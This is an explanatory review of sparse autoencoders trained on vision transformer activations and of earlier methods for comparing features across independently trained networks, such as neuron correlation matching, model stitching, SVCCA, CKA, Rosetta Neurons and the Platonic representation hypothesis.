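# Sparse autoencoders for vision models, and comparing learned features across independently trained networks

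## What a sparse autoencoder does to a vision transformer's activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds each activation vector of a larger network as a sum of a few directions, chosen from thousands. A vision model turns an image into vectors of several hundred numbers each, and people can seldom tell what any single number represents. Many of the SAE's directions, however, respond to things people can name, such as a colour, a dog's face or lines that run to a vanishing point. Researchers developed the method on language models, then applied it to vision models, and now also use it to compare vision models with each other.

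### Patches and the class token

Most of the vision models in this line of work are vision transformers (ViTs). The transformer comes from language processing, where it takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible, cutting each image into square patches and treating each patch as a token.

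An image $H$ pixels high and $W$ pixels wide, cut into patches $P$ pixels on a side, gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. The usual input is 224 by 224 pixels, so 16-pixel patches form a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels in three colour channels, or 768 raw numbers, which a learned linear map converts into a vector of the model's working width. In ViT-B, the "Base" size with 12 layers and about 86 million parameters, that width is also 768, but this is a coincidence, since the larger ViT-L can use the same patches and has a width of 1,024. The model also adds a learned position vector to each patch vector, because nothing else marks where in the image the patch came from.

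The model places one more vector, the class token (usually written CLS), before the patches. It starts the same for every image and belongs to no patch. Its state after the last layer serves as the summary of the whole image, and in the original design the classifier predicts the label from that vector alone. So 197 vectors enter the first layer, and every layer outputs 197 vectors of 768 numbers each.

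Each layer $\ell$ changes the vectors in two steps:

$$z'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

LN is a normalisation. MSA, multi-headed self-attention, moves information between positions, and the MLP, a small two-layer network, processes each position separately. Both steps add their output to the vector that came in, so the vector at each position is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. In late layers, a patch's vector therefore describes more than its own 16 by 16 pixels. After ten or eleven rounds of attention, the vector for a patch of grass may well carry information about the cow next to it.

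SAE researchers leave this pretrained model, the backbone, unchanged. They run a large image collection through it and store the activation vectors from one chosen layer, which become the SAE's training data. The collection is usually the ImageNet training set, which has 1.28 million images. One layer of a ViT-B with 16-pixel patches (ViT-B/16) produces about 251 million patch vectors from it, but few researchers use them all. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 million patch vectors from layer 11 of 12. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) uses four random patches per image for most of the ViT families it covers. Other SAEs are trained on the CLS vector, one per image, so their features can show what an image contains but not where.

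### Neurons, directions and superposition

There is little reason to expect that we can understand a patch vector in the residual stream by taking its 768 coordinates one by one and looking for images that increase each of them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a thought experiment. Suppose we multiply every vector by some invertible matrix $M$ and apply $M^{-1}$ in the weights that receive the vectors. The model computes exactly what it did before, but each coordinate now holds a different mixture of the original ones. In the paper's terms, such a space has no privileged basis, which means that nothing makes its axes more meaningful than any other set of directions.

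Inside the MLP blocks, the axes are special because a non-linear function acts on each one separately, so it makes sense to call the coordinates there neurons. Some neurons respond to one nameable thing. For example, neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier older than the ViT, detect curves. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no evident connection.

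Elhage and colleagues explain this by superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons. At most $n$ directions can be perpendicular to each other in $n$ dimensions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. A network can thus give many features a direction each, with some interference, since an active feature also registers faintly along directions close to its own. This interference causes few problems when features are sparse. Whiskers, railway tracks and sheet music are each absent from nearly all photographs, so two features that interfere will seldom occur together.

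"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrated that a small network can store more features than it has dimensions. The network had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. With dense features, it stored the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 produces a reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour. It produces about −0.81 on the other two directions, which the ReLU sets to zero.

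This account depends on the linear representation hypothesis, under which each feature $f_i$ has a direction $W_{f_i}$ and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

$$x = x_{f_1} W_{f_1} + x_{f_2} W_{f_2} + \dots$$

The features may be complicated non-linear functions of the pixels, as only the step from features to activation vector has to be linear. If the hypothesis holds, a network with polysemantic neurons has a larger number of cleaner directions, so it makes sense to look for them.

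Whether the hypothesis holds for large vision models is less certain than the popularity of SAEs might suggest. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) collect objections from later work that some features may need a subspace of several dimensions or a curved surface rather than a line, and that some may interact, so a plain sum misdescribes them. They also point out that meeting every structural condition (many directions, nearly perpendicular, few in use at a time) doesn't guarantee that people will recognise what the directions stand for.

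Elhage and colleagues leaned towards defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network will reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and they counted curve detectors as features because these recur across capable vision models. That definition is awkward for comparing networks because it partly assumes the recurrence that the comparison is meant to test. It is safer to define a feature more neutrally, as a property of the input that a network is thought to represent internally, whether or not any tool has found it.

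### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE tries to recover the list of directions from the activations alone, without labels. For an activation vector $x$ of $d$ numbers and a hidden layer of $m$ units, where $m$ is several times larger than $d$, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version as

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

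The first equation is the encoder and the second is the decoder. The $m$ units whose values make up $z$ are called latents. The offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ is usually near the centre of the activations, so the SAE describes how $x$ differs from a typical vector. Each latent has a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines when it becomes active, and a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, called its decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when active. Together, the decoder vectors form the dictionary. Someone who looks at the images on which a latent is most active may describe it as "dog face". This description, called the concept, is a human interpretation of the latent and can be wrong. The latent also may not correspond to a feature of the network.

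Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' absolute values, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the error. Without a limit like this, an SAE with more latents than dimensions could copy $x$ perfectly, and we would learn nothing about $x$ from it.

Researchers want to limit the *number* of active latents, but a count provides no useful gradient for training, so they penalize the L1 sum instead. This penalty pulls every activation toward zero, including those that should be large. It can also fall without fewer latents being active, because halving all the latents and doubling all the decoder vectors halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) describes the common fix, which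 is to hold every decoder vector at length one. Stevens and colleagues trained SAEs of this type on vision models, with 24,576 latents, and rescaled the decoder vectors after each update. They tried three values of $\lambda$ and chose between them by inspecting the resulting latents.

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, dropped the penalty and built the limit into the encoder:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

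TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. This lets the researcher choose the number of active latents directly instead of searching over $\lambda$, and TopK doesn't shrink the values it keeps. In Gao and colleagues' tests on language models, TopK also reconstructed activations better than the ReLU version at equal sparsity, and its advantage grew with the size of the SAE.

A fixed $k$, however, gives a patch of empty sky as many latents as a patch of crowded street. BatchTopK, a variant by Bussmann and colleagues, keeps the $B \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ vectors, so $k$ becomes an average. After training, it switches to a fixed threshold so that the code for one vector does not depend on the others in its batch. On a small language model, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. *Beyond Semantics* uses BatchTopK on its vision backbones,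 with an average of 30 active latents and a dictionary 32 times the backbone's width.

### One patch vector, step by step

This example uses a ViT-B/16 and a TopK SAE with 6,144 latents, of which 32 may be active at once. The SAE has eight times as many latents as the activation vector has dimensions. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ratio for its vision models, and 32 is one of the values that Bussmann and colleagues tested for the number of active latents. The image patch in this example lies on a dog's muzzle.

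Its vector leaves the chosen layer as 768 numbers, almost none of them zero. The SAE subtracts $b_{\text{pre}}$ and takes the dot product of the result with each of the 6,144 encoder rows. A row that points in the same direction as the result scores high, and a row at right angles to it scores zero. TopK keeps the 32 highest scores and sets the other 6,112 to zero. Suppose the highest score belongs to a latent that people have labelled "dog face", and the next two belong to latents for short brown fur and for wet, shiny surfaces. The remaining latents are weaker, and nobody has managed to name them.

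The decoder then multiplies each of the 32 decoder vectors by its latent's activation, sums the results and adds $b_{\text{pre}}$ back. The output $\hat{x}$ is a vector of 768 numbers that approximates the original $x$. The difference $x - \hat{x}$ is the part of $x$ that the dictionary failed to capture. Between the encoder and the decoder, the patch vector is represented by just 32 pairs, each containing a latent's index and its activation. Researchers read this short list.

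The two matrices together have about 9.4 million weights, roughly a ninth of the parameters of the ViT-B. The 196 patches of an image produce 6,272 nonzero activations, so the average latent is active on about one patch per image. Individual latents vary widely around that average. A latent for a common texture can be active on half the patches in an image, while one for sheet music may stay at zero for thousands of images in a row.

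### Reconstruction, sparsity and dead latents

The standard measure of how much of the original the SAE preserves is $R^2$. With the activation vectors stacked as the rows of a matrix $A$, their reconstructions in $\hat{A}$ and their mean in $\bar{A}$, Thasarathan and colleagues define it as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\|A - \hat{A}\|_F^2}{\|A - \bar{A}\|_F^2}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always returned the mean vector would score 0. The SAEs that they trained on one vision model at a time averaged 0.8 for one backbone and 0.7 for two others, so between a fifth and a third of the variance stayed outside the dictionary.

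That remainder can matter more than its size suggests. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of an SAE with 16 million latents. On a common fidelity measure, where deleting the activations scores 0% and leaving them unchanged scores 100%, the SAE scored 98.2%. Yet GPT-4's prediction loss rose to that of a language model trained with a tenth of its compute.

L0 measures sparsity as the number of nonzero latents for a given input. A TopK SAE has an L0 of at most $k$ by construction; for other variants, researchers measure it after training. L0 can differ greatly between layers of the same backbone. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), SAEs with 6,144 latents on a middle layer had 552 active per token, while SAEs with 3,072 latents on a late layer had 76.

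$R^2$ and L0 need to be interpreted together, and even then they can mislead. Chiaburu and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on three vision backbones and got $R^2$ values above 0.92, but about half of all latents were active, which is hardly sparse. An alternative design that selects latents one after another reached $R^2$ values between 0.89 and 0.99 with fewer than 1% of latents active. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an SAE that has unlimited latents but can activate only one at a time. It can assign a separate latent to every vector, which makes its reconstruction perfect and as sparse as possible even though it has learned no structure.

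A dead latent is one that has stopped activating. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity, which for 16-pixel patches would be about 51,000 images. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their experiments died. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that makes dead latents reconstruct what the live ones have missed. Dead latents waste computation and make dictionaries harder to compare. Each still has a decoder vector, which describes nothing, so the measured share of latents that two dictionaries have in common depends on whether it includes the dead ones.

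### The backbones

Five pretrained models come up often. Their Base versions have nearly the same architecture. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), for example, lists both CLIP's image encoder and DINOv2 with 12 blocks, a width of 768 and about 86 million parameters. The models differ mainly in their training objectives.

| Backbone | Training objective |
| --- | --- |
| Supervised ViT | Predict the class label that people gave to each image |
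| CLIP | Place an image's vector close to that of its own caption and far from those of the other captions in the batch |
| SigLIP | Learn from images and captions as CLIP does, but with a separate match-or-no-match decision for every pairing (a sigmoid loss) |
| DINOv2 | Without labels or text, match the output of a teacher copy of the network across different crops of an image, and for hidden patches |
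| MAE | Without labels or text, fill in the pixels of hidden patches |

DINOv2 and SigLIP differ in their training data and patch grids as well as their objectives. DINOv2 learned from 142 million images and SigLIP from captioned pictures off the web, so a difference between the two could come from the data as easily as from the loss. At 224 pixels, DINOv2 uses 14-pixel patches and produces 256 patch vectors and a CLS vector, while SigLIP with 16-pixel patches produces 196 patch vectors and no CLS vector.

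Activations from CLIP and DINOv2 are not comparable just because both have width 768. The argument about the matrix $M$ applies between networks as well as within one, so the axes of CLIP's residual stream have no relation to those of DINOv2's, and the angle between a decoder vector from one and a decoder vector from the other is meaningless. The latents of two separately trained SAEs also come in no common order, and even two SAEs trained on the *same* activations from different random starts learn partly different dictionaries. Any correspondence between networks has to come from elsewhere, for instance from how latents behave on the same images, or from a crosscoder, a single SAE that encodes several models at once. Researchers who study vision models with SAEs therefore have to determine separately what one network represents and whether another, independently trained network represents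 the same.

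## Comparing networks before sparse autoencoders, 2015 to 2023

Researchers were comparing separately trained networks years before they had SAEs. Some tried to match individual neurons across networks, while others scored the similarity of whole layers with a single number. Both groups had difficulty because two networks can represent the same features and still produce very different activations.

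### Why separately trained networks do not line up

Swapping any two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of 96 neurons has about $10^{150}$ possible orderings, and which one a network has depends on its random starting weights. Neuron 5 of one network therefore has no special relation to neuron 5 of another, even when both have the same architecture and training data.

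Reordering one network's coordinates can undo a permutation but not a rotation. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so the axes of two networks can differ there by a rotation, which makes each coordinate in one network a mixture of the other's coordinates. The MLP blocks do have a privileged basis, but two networks may still spread the same few features over their neurons in different mixtures, since each network learns its own weights.

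The vectors may also differ in width, as those of ViT-B and ViT-L do, in which case their dot product is undefined. Researchers instead run the same $n$ images through both networks and compare the resulting matrices, $X$ ($n \times p_1$) and $Y$ ($n \times p_2$). Row $i$ of both matrices comes from the same image, but the columns have no such correspondence.

A layer in one network has no agreed counterpart in another. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi et al., 2019) found that the extra layers in deeper convolutional networks behaved as if they had been inserted between the layers of shallower ones. So layer 6 of one network might correspond best to layer 6 of another, to layer 11, or to something between two layers. A common workaround is to score the similarity of every pair of layers and report the highest score.

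Vision transformers can also divide the same image into different patch grids. SigLIP, for example, uses 196 patches and DINOv2 uses 256. The grid edges line up only every 112 pixels, and each of SigLIP's 16-pixel patches overlaps four of DINOv2's 14-pixel patches. Researchers can resample one grid to the size of the other, which slightly blurs locations, or use one vector per image, which discards location information.

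### Two features and a rotation

Suppose network A stores two independent features of equal variance, $s_1$ for whiskers and $s_2$ for railway tracks, on one neuron each. Network B stores the same features rotated by 45 degrees:

$$a = (s_1,\ s_2), \qquad b = \left(\frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}},\ \frac{s_2 - s_1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Rotating network B's vector back recovers $s_1$ and $s_2$ exactly, so B carries the same information as A. But the correlation between any neuron of A and any neuron of B has size $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71 (one of the four is negative), so no neuron has a clear match. Comparing neurons one at a time would therefore suggest that the networks are only moderately similar.

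A rotation still preserves all distances between images, so two images that are close together in A are equally close in B. Linear CKA is a score that depends only on such relations between images, so it is exactly 1 here.

### Pairing neurons by correlation

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of a classifier derived from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random starting weights, and all four reached an accuracy between 58.6% and 58.9%. For each channel (a convolutional layer's counterpart of a neuron), Li and colleagues recorded the activations across the validation images and all positions within them. They then computed the correlation of every channel in one network with every channel in the same layer of another:

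$$c_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(a_i - \mu_{a_i})(b_j - \mu_{b_j})\big]}{\sigma_{a_i}\,\sigma_{b_j}}$$

Dividing by the standard deviations removes differences in scale, so a channel with large activations can match one with small activations.

They paired the channels in two ways. In a semi-matching, each channel of the first network takes its most correlated channel in the second, and several may take the same one. In a one-to-one matching, each channel has exactly one partner, and the goal is the highest total correlation. Finding that matching is known as the assignment problem. Li and colleagues cite the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm for it, but the standard method is the Hungarian algorithm, which researchers later also used to match SAE latents. A small made-up case shows how it works:

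| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $a_1$ | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| $a_2$ | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| $a_3$ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If we take the highest correlation first, we pair $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_3$ with $b_3$. That leaves $a_2$ with $b_2$ at 0.3, for a total of 1.8. The Hungarian algorithm does better:

1. It converts correlations into costs by subtracting each one from the highest in its row. The rows become (0, 0.1, 0.8), (0, 0.5, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.3, 0).
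2. It subtracts the lowest cost in each column from the whole column. Only the second column changes, to (0, 0.4, 0.2).
3. It looks for a set of zeros with exactly one in every row and every column. Here the zeros give $a_1$–$b_2$, $a_2$–$b_1$ and $a_3$–$b_3$, with a total correlation of 2.2.

The subtractions don't change which matching is best, because a complete matching uses one entry from each row and each column, so every matching's total changes by the same amount. No remaining cost is negative, so a complete matching made only of zeros must be the best. If there is no such matching, the algorithm covers all the zeros with as few rows and columns as possible. It then subtracts the smallest uncovered cost from every uncovered entry, adds it wherever a covered row crosses a covered column, and searches again for a complete matching of zeros. The amount of computation grows roughly with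 the cube of the number of neurons.

A one-to-one matching can make networks look more different than they are. Li and colleagues give the example of one network with six filters for human faces and another with five. The matching pairs the sixth filter with an almost unrelated one because the second network's five face filters are already matched.

Li and colleagues found that many channels in one network had near-perfect counterparts in another, especially in the first layer. The share of channels with no match above a correlation of 0.5 was 17% in the first convolutional layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. They concluded that the networks share a core set of features, but that some rarer features appear in only some networks.

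The rotation example gives some reason to doubt the second half of that conclusion. Rotating two features leaves the correlations at 0.71, which would count as a match. If a network spreads four features evenly over four neurons, every correlation falls to 0.5, and all four neurons count as unmatched even though both networks represent all four features.

Li and colleagues checked for such mixtures by predicting each channel from a weighted sum of the other network's channels. They added an L1 penalty, as in an SAE, to keep most of the weights at zero. Good predictions used an average of 4.7 channels in the first layer and 2.5 in the second, so some of the apparent differences in those layers were small mixtures. In the third to fifth layers the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks really differed there or the prediction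 model had failed to train properly.

### Stitching one network to another

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi tested compatibility more directly in 2015, by joining the first part of one network to the last part of another. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe the method, now called model stitching. An image passes through the first $k$ layers of network $f$, then through a small trained layer $h$, and then through the remaining layers of network $g$:

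$$F = g_m \circ \dots \circ g_{k+1} \circ h \circ f_k \circ \dots \circ f_1$$

The layer $h$ is an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus an offset, so it can undo permutations, rotations and differences in width. If the stitched network $F$ performs well, the later layers of $g$ can use the output of the early layers of $f$.

Lenc and Vedaldi stitched a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on Places-365, a collection of scene photographs, without losing much performance. Early layers were more interchangeable than late ones, which fits the high match rate that Li and colleagues found in the first layer of their networks. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues extended the result to networks with different training objectives and found that self-supervised models align closely with supervised ones.

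A successful stitch is weak evidence that two networks have the same features. It shows that $f$ contains the information $g$ needs, in a form that an affine map can extract. Network $f$ may also represent many other things that $h$ discards. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also cites two studies from 2025 in which networks agreed in function even though their internal representations did not align.

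### SVCCA and CKA

In 2017 Raghu and colleagues introduced singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which gives a similarity score without a stitched network. It first reduces each layer to the principal components that explain most of its variance, for example 99%. It then finds the pair of directions, one in each network, along which the activations correlate most strongly. It repeats this step, keeping each new pair uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until no directions are left. The score is the average of these correlations. For the whiskers and tracks above, SVCCA gives 1 because it can search along any direction, not just the neurons' axes.

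Kornblith and colleagues objected that canonical correlation gives the same score after any invertible linear map of a layer, including one that stretches some directions enormously and shrinks others. They proved that a score with this property is the same for every network once a layer has as many neurons as there are images, which makes it useless. They also argued that the relative size of directions is meaningful, because networks trained from different random starts tend to agree on the largest ones.

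They proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead, which *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, a survey from 2025, counts among the most widely used measures for comparing networks. In its linear form, with the mean of each neuron already subtracted, it is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The numerator of CKA sums the squared covariances between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other, apart from a constant factor that cancels. We get the same number by taking the dot product between each network's activations for every pair of images, then comparing the two resulting tables. CKA therefore measures how much the networks agree on which images are similar, on a scale from 0 to 1.

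In the rotation example, with variances of 1, the four covariances between A and B each have size 0.71, so their squares add up to 2. Each network's own covariance matrix has two ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is $\sqrt{2}$. The denominator is the product of the two norms, which is also 2, so CKA is 1.

CKA stays the same when a layer's activations are rotated, permuted or uniformly rescaled, but it changes if only some directions grow. To test it, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. For each layer of one copy, they checked whether the most similar layer of another copy was the one at the same depth. This was true 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, but only 9.9% or 15.1% of the time with SVCCA, depending on how the correlations were averaged. The difference was much smaller for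 transformers, where all the scores did reasonably well.

Kornblith and colleagues used CKA and found that wider networks are more similar to each other. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 had similar early layers to networks trained on the related CIFAR-100, but different late ones. In the 64-unit layer before the classifier, two networks trained on CIFAR-10 shared a subspace of only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

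However, we can't determine from a CKA score alone how many features two networks share, or which ones. Suppose that two networks have ten independent features each, all equally strong, and that nine are the same in both. CKA is 9/10, or 0.90. Now suppose that they share only one feature, but that its activations are three times as large as those of the other nine in each network. The shared feature contributes $9^2 = 81$ to the numerator, and the denominator is $81 + 9 = 90$, so CKA is again 0.90.

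### Curve detectors and the claim of universality

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, returned to individual neurons. In InceptionV1, they had found a family of curve detectors, each responding to curved edges in a particular orientation. They also found similar detectors in other image classifiers, such as AlexNet and residual networks. From this they proposed universality, the claim that analogous features, and analogous connections between them, form across different models and tasks.

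They presented universality as a speculative claim, and their direct evidence covered only a few low-level features. Curves and edges are useful for almost any visual task, so it would be surprising if a good classifier lacked them. It doesn't follow that two networks also agree on the more abstract features of late layers, where Li and colleagues had found far fewer matches. (Liv Gorton later used SAEs to find further curve detectors in InceptionV1.)

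### Rosetta Neurons and Rosetta concepts

In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid and colleagues (2023) searched for matching neurons across a much more varied set of models. Five of their eight models analyse images: a supervised ResNet-50, a CLIP ResNet-50, two models trained with DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2) and an MAE. The other three were GANs, which generate images from random numbers. If all eight have neurons for the same things, it's hard to attribute the similarity to a shared architecture or objective.

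The search starts with 1,600 images generated by one of the GANs. The method runs each image through the other models and stores an activation map for every unit in every layer, showing where in the image the unit is active. If two maps differ in size, including because of unequal patch grids, the method interpolates them to the same size. It then correlates the maps of each pair of units across all images and positions. Two units from different models match if each is among the five units in its own model that correlate most with the other.

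Dravid and colleagues matched every model to the GAN and kept the GAN units that had a match in every model. They merged duplicates by matching the GAN with itself in the same way. About 50 concepts typically remained. For the ImageNet class "tench", a fish that people usually hold up for the camera, the concepts included the fish, the person's head and hand, contours, shading and skin tone.

They also used the matches when searching for the GAN input that would reproduce a given photograph, requiring the matched GAN units to be active in the same places as their partners. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how close the reproduction's pixels are to the photograph's, from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels. The matches therefore carry some usable information about images.

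Fifty is few, though, compared with the 36,864 neurons in the MLP blocks of a single ViT-B. The procedure also misses any feature that the GAN does not have in a single unit, or that one of the models spreads over several. Because the matching rule sets no minimum correlation, some pairs would pass even between unrelated networks, although requiring all models to match the same GAN unit makes this rarer. Rosetta Neurons show that very different vision models have some neurons in common, but the method doesn't measure what share of their features this represents. The search still works in bigger models. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) shows image examples of Rosetta Neurons shared by an image generator and CLIP models at four model sizes.

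Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, looked for shared units that need not be single neurons. They compared four video transformers:

- TCOW, which tracks objects that disappear behind or inside others
- VideoMAE trained to classify actions
- VideoMAE trained without labels
- InternVideo, trained on videos and images with text

Kowal and colleagues use the model's activations to divide each video into regions that stay together over time, then cluster similar regions across 30 videos. They call each cluster a concept, so a concept here is a group of activations rather than a human description. They estimate how much a concept matters by masking many concepts at once and measuring the damage to the model's output.

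To compare concepts from different models, they record which parts of the videos each one covers, as a mask $B$. The score is the region that all the masks share, divided by the region that at least one of them covers:

$$R = \frac{|B^1 \cap B^2 \cap B^3 \cap B^4|}{|B^1 \cup B^2 \cup B^3 \cup B^4|}$$

Kowal and colleagues kept the most important 15% of concepts in each model and required $R$ to exceed 0.15. This left 40 groups of four, with an average overlap of 17.1%, against 0.6% for all possible groups of four. The contrast is less impressive than it looks, because the threshold guarantees an average above 15%, which the selected groups exceed only slightly. Also, developers usually train a VideoMAE classifier by fine-tuning the version trained without labels. If the two VideoMAE models here are related this way, the four models are not all independently trained.

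In the paper's examples, early layers in all four models divide the video by position and time, and middle layers follow individual objects. The middle layers of every model except TCOW, which was trained on synthetic videos, also track hands. In deep layers, every model except InternVideo, which was trained mainly on still images, picks out a container before an object drops into it. These exceptions suggest that training data affects which features a network learns.

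### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues made the boldest claim about convergence. Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that networks with different objectives, data and even input types are converging on the same statistical model of reality. They argue that images and captions are both evidence about the same world, and that larger models trained on more tasks have fewer ways to represent that world well. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

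Huh and colleagues measured agreement with mutual nearest neighbours. For each image $i$, they found the $k$ most similar images according to each network and computed the share that the two lists have in common:

$$s_i = \frac{|\mathcal{N}_k^A(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

The score is the average over all images. The study compared 78 vision models on Places-365 photographs and grouped them by their performance on a benchmark of varied visual tasks. The strongest models agreed with one another most. The study also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions with $k = 10$, and found that better language models agreed more with vision models.

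Several groups re-examined these results in 2026, mostly the comparison between vision and language. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that large models can score higher for two purely statistical reasons. The first is width. If two unrelated networks each produced 768 numbers of pure noise with equal variance, their linear CKA on 1,024 images would be about $768/(1{,}024 + 768)$, or 0.43, instead of 0. The effect is usually smaller for real activations, which concentrate their variance in fewer directions, but it still grows with width. The second is depth, because deeper models have more layer pairs to compare, and the best score among several hundred pairs will be high partly by chance.

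To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the images of one network so that the rows no longer corresponded. They repeated the whole analysis on the shuffled data, including the search for the best layer pair, and counted only similarity above the level that chance rarely exceeds. Linear CKA between vision and language models correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability before this correction and at 0.45 after it. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry.

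Koepke and colleagues then questioned the neighbour result too. In a set of only 1,024 images, an image may have the same neighbours in two models simply because the set contains no closer ones. When the set grew to 15 million images, the agreement between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It held steady only if $k$ grew in proportion to the set, which suggests that the two kinds of model share broad categories but not finer distinctions. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) go further in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, arguing that no linear map can align existing vision and language representations and that scale will not change this.

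Agreement between vision models has been more robust. Koepke and colleagues report that agreement between models with the same input type stayed stable as the collection grew. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that agreement between later layers of vision models peaked at 0.538 on the Wikipedia images. On the same data, agreement between the vision model DINOv3 and a language model peaked at 0.143, although vision–language agreement passed 0.3 on collections with cleaner captions.

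A score of 0.538 means that, on average, slightly more than five of an image's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, far above the chance level of about 0.01. But two networks can place the same images close together for different reasons, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. For example, a photograph of a brown dog on grass may have another such photograph as its nearest neighbour in both networks, in one because both show dogs and in the other because of the colours and the lawn. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to break each network's activations into separate features before comparing them.

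## Sparse autoencoders applied to single vision models

Researchers had to find out whether the latents of a single vision model are worth comparing before they could use latents to compare models. SAEs needed few changes to move from language to images, but checking what the SAEs found was harder.

### The first dictionaries

Hugo Fry posted an early SAE for a vision transformer on the forum LessWrong in April 2024. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reproduces it and lists its settings. Fry used the CLS vector of CLIP's ViT-L and gave the SAE 65,536 latents, 64 for each dimension of the vector. An average of 26 latents were active per image. In summer 2024, Gytis Daujotas published two LessWrong posts, the second of which used CLIP latents to edit the output of an image generator. Rao and colleagues (2024)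 used CLIP's text encoder to name each latent automatically and built a classifier on the named latents.

Oddly, when reconstructions from Fry's SAE replaced the original activations, CLIP's own training loss on ImageNet pictures fell from 1.895 to 1.775. Lim and colleagues saw the same effect in their copy. This is probably because CLIP learned from a much broader collection of images. An SAE trained only on ImageNet can drop directions that matter little for ImageNet pictures, and losing them may even help there. If so, the dictionary describes CLIP's behaviour on ImageNet and may lack features that CLIP uses for other kinds of images.

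InceptionV1 was a better test of whether SAEs find anything new, because researchers had already catalogued its neurons by hand. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) trained SAEs on five of its early layers. A convolutional network has an activation vector for each position in the image, and Gorton sampled ten positions per image, favouring large activations because most positions show only background. To interpret a latent, Gorton looked at images from ten levels of activation, since the strongest examples alone can make a latent look more coherent than it is.

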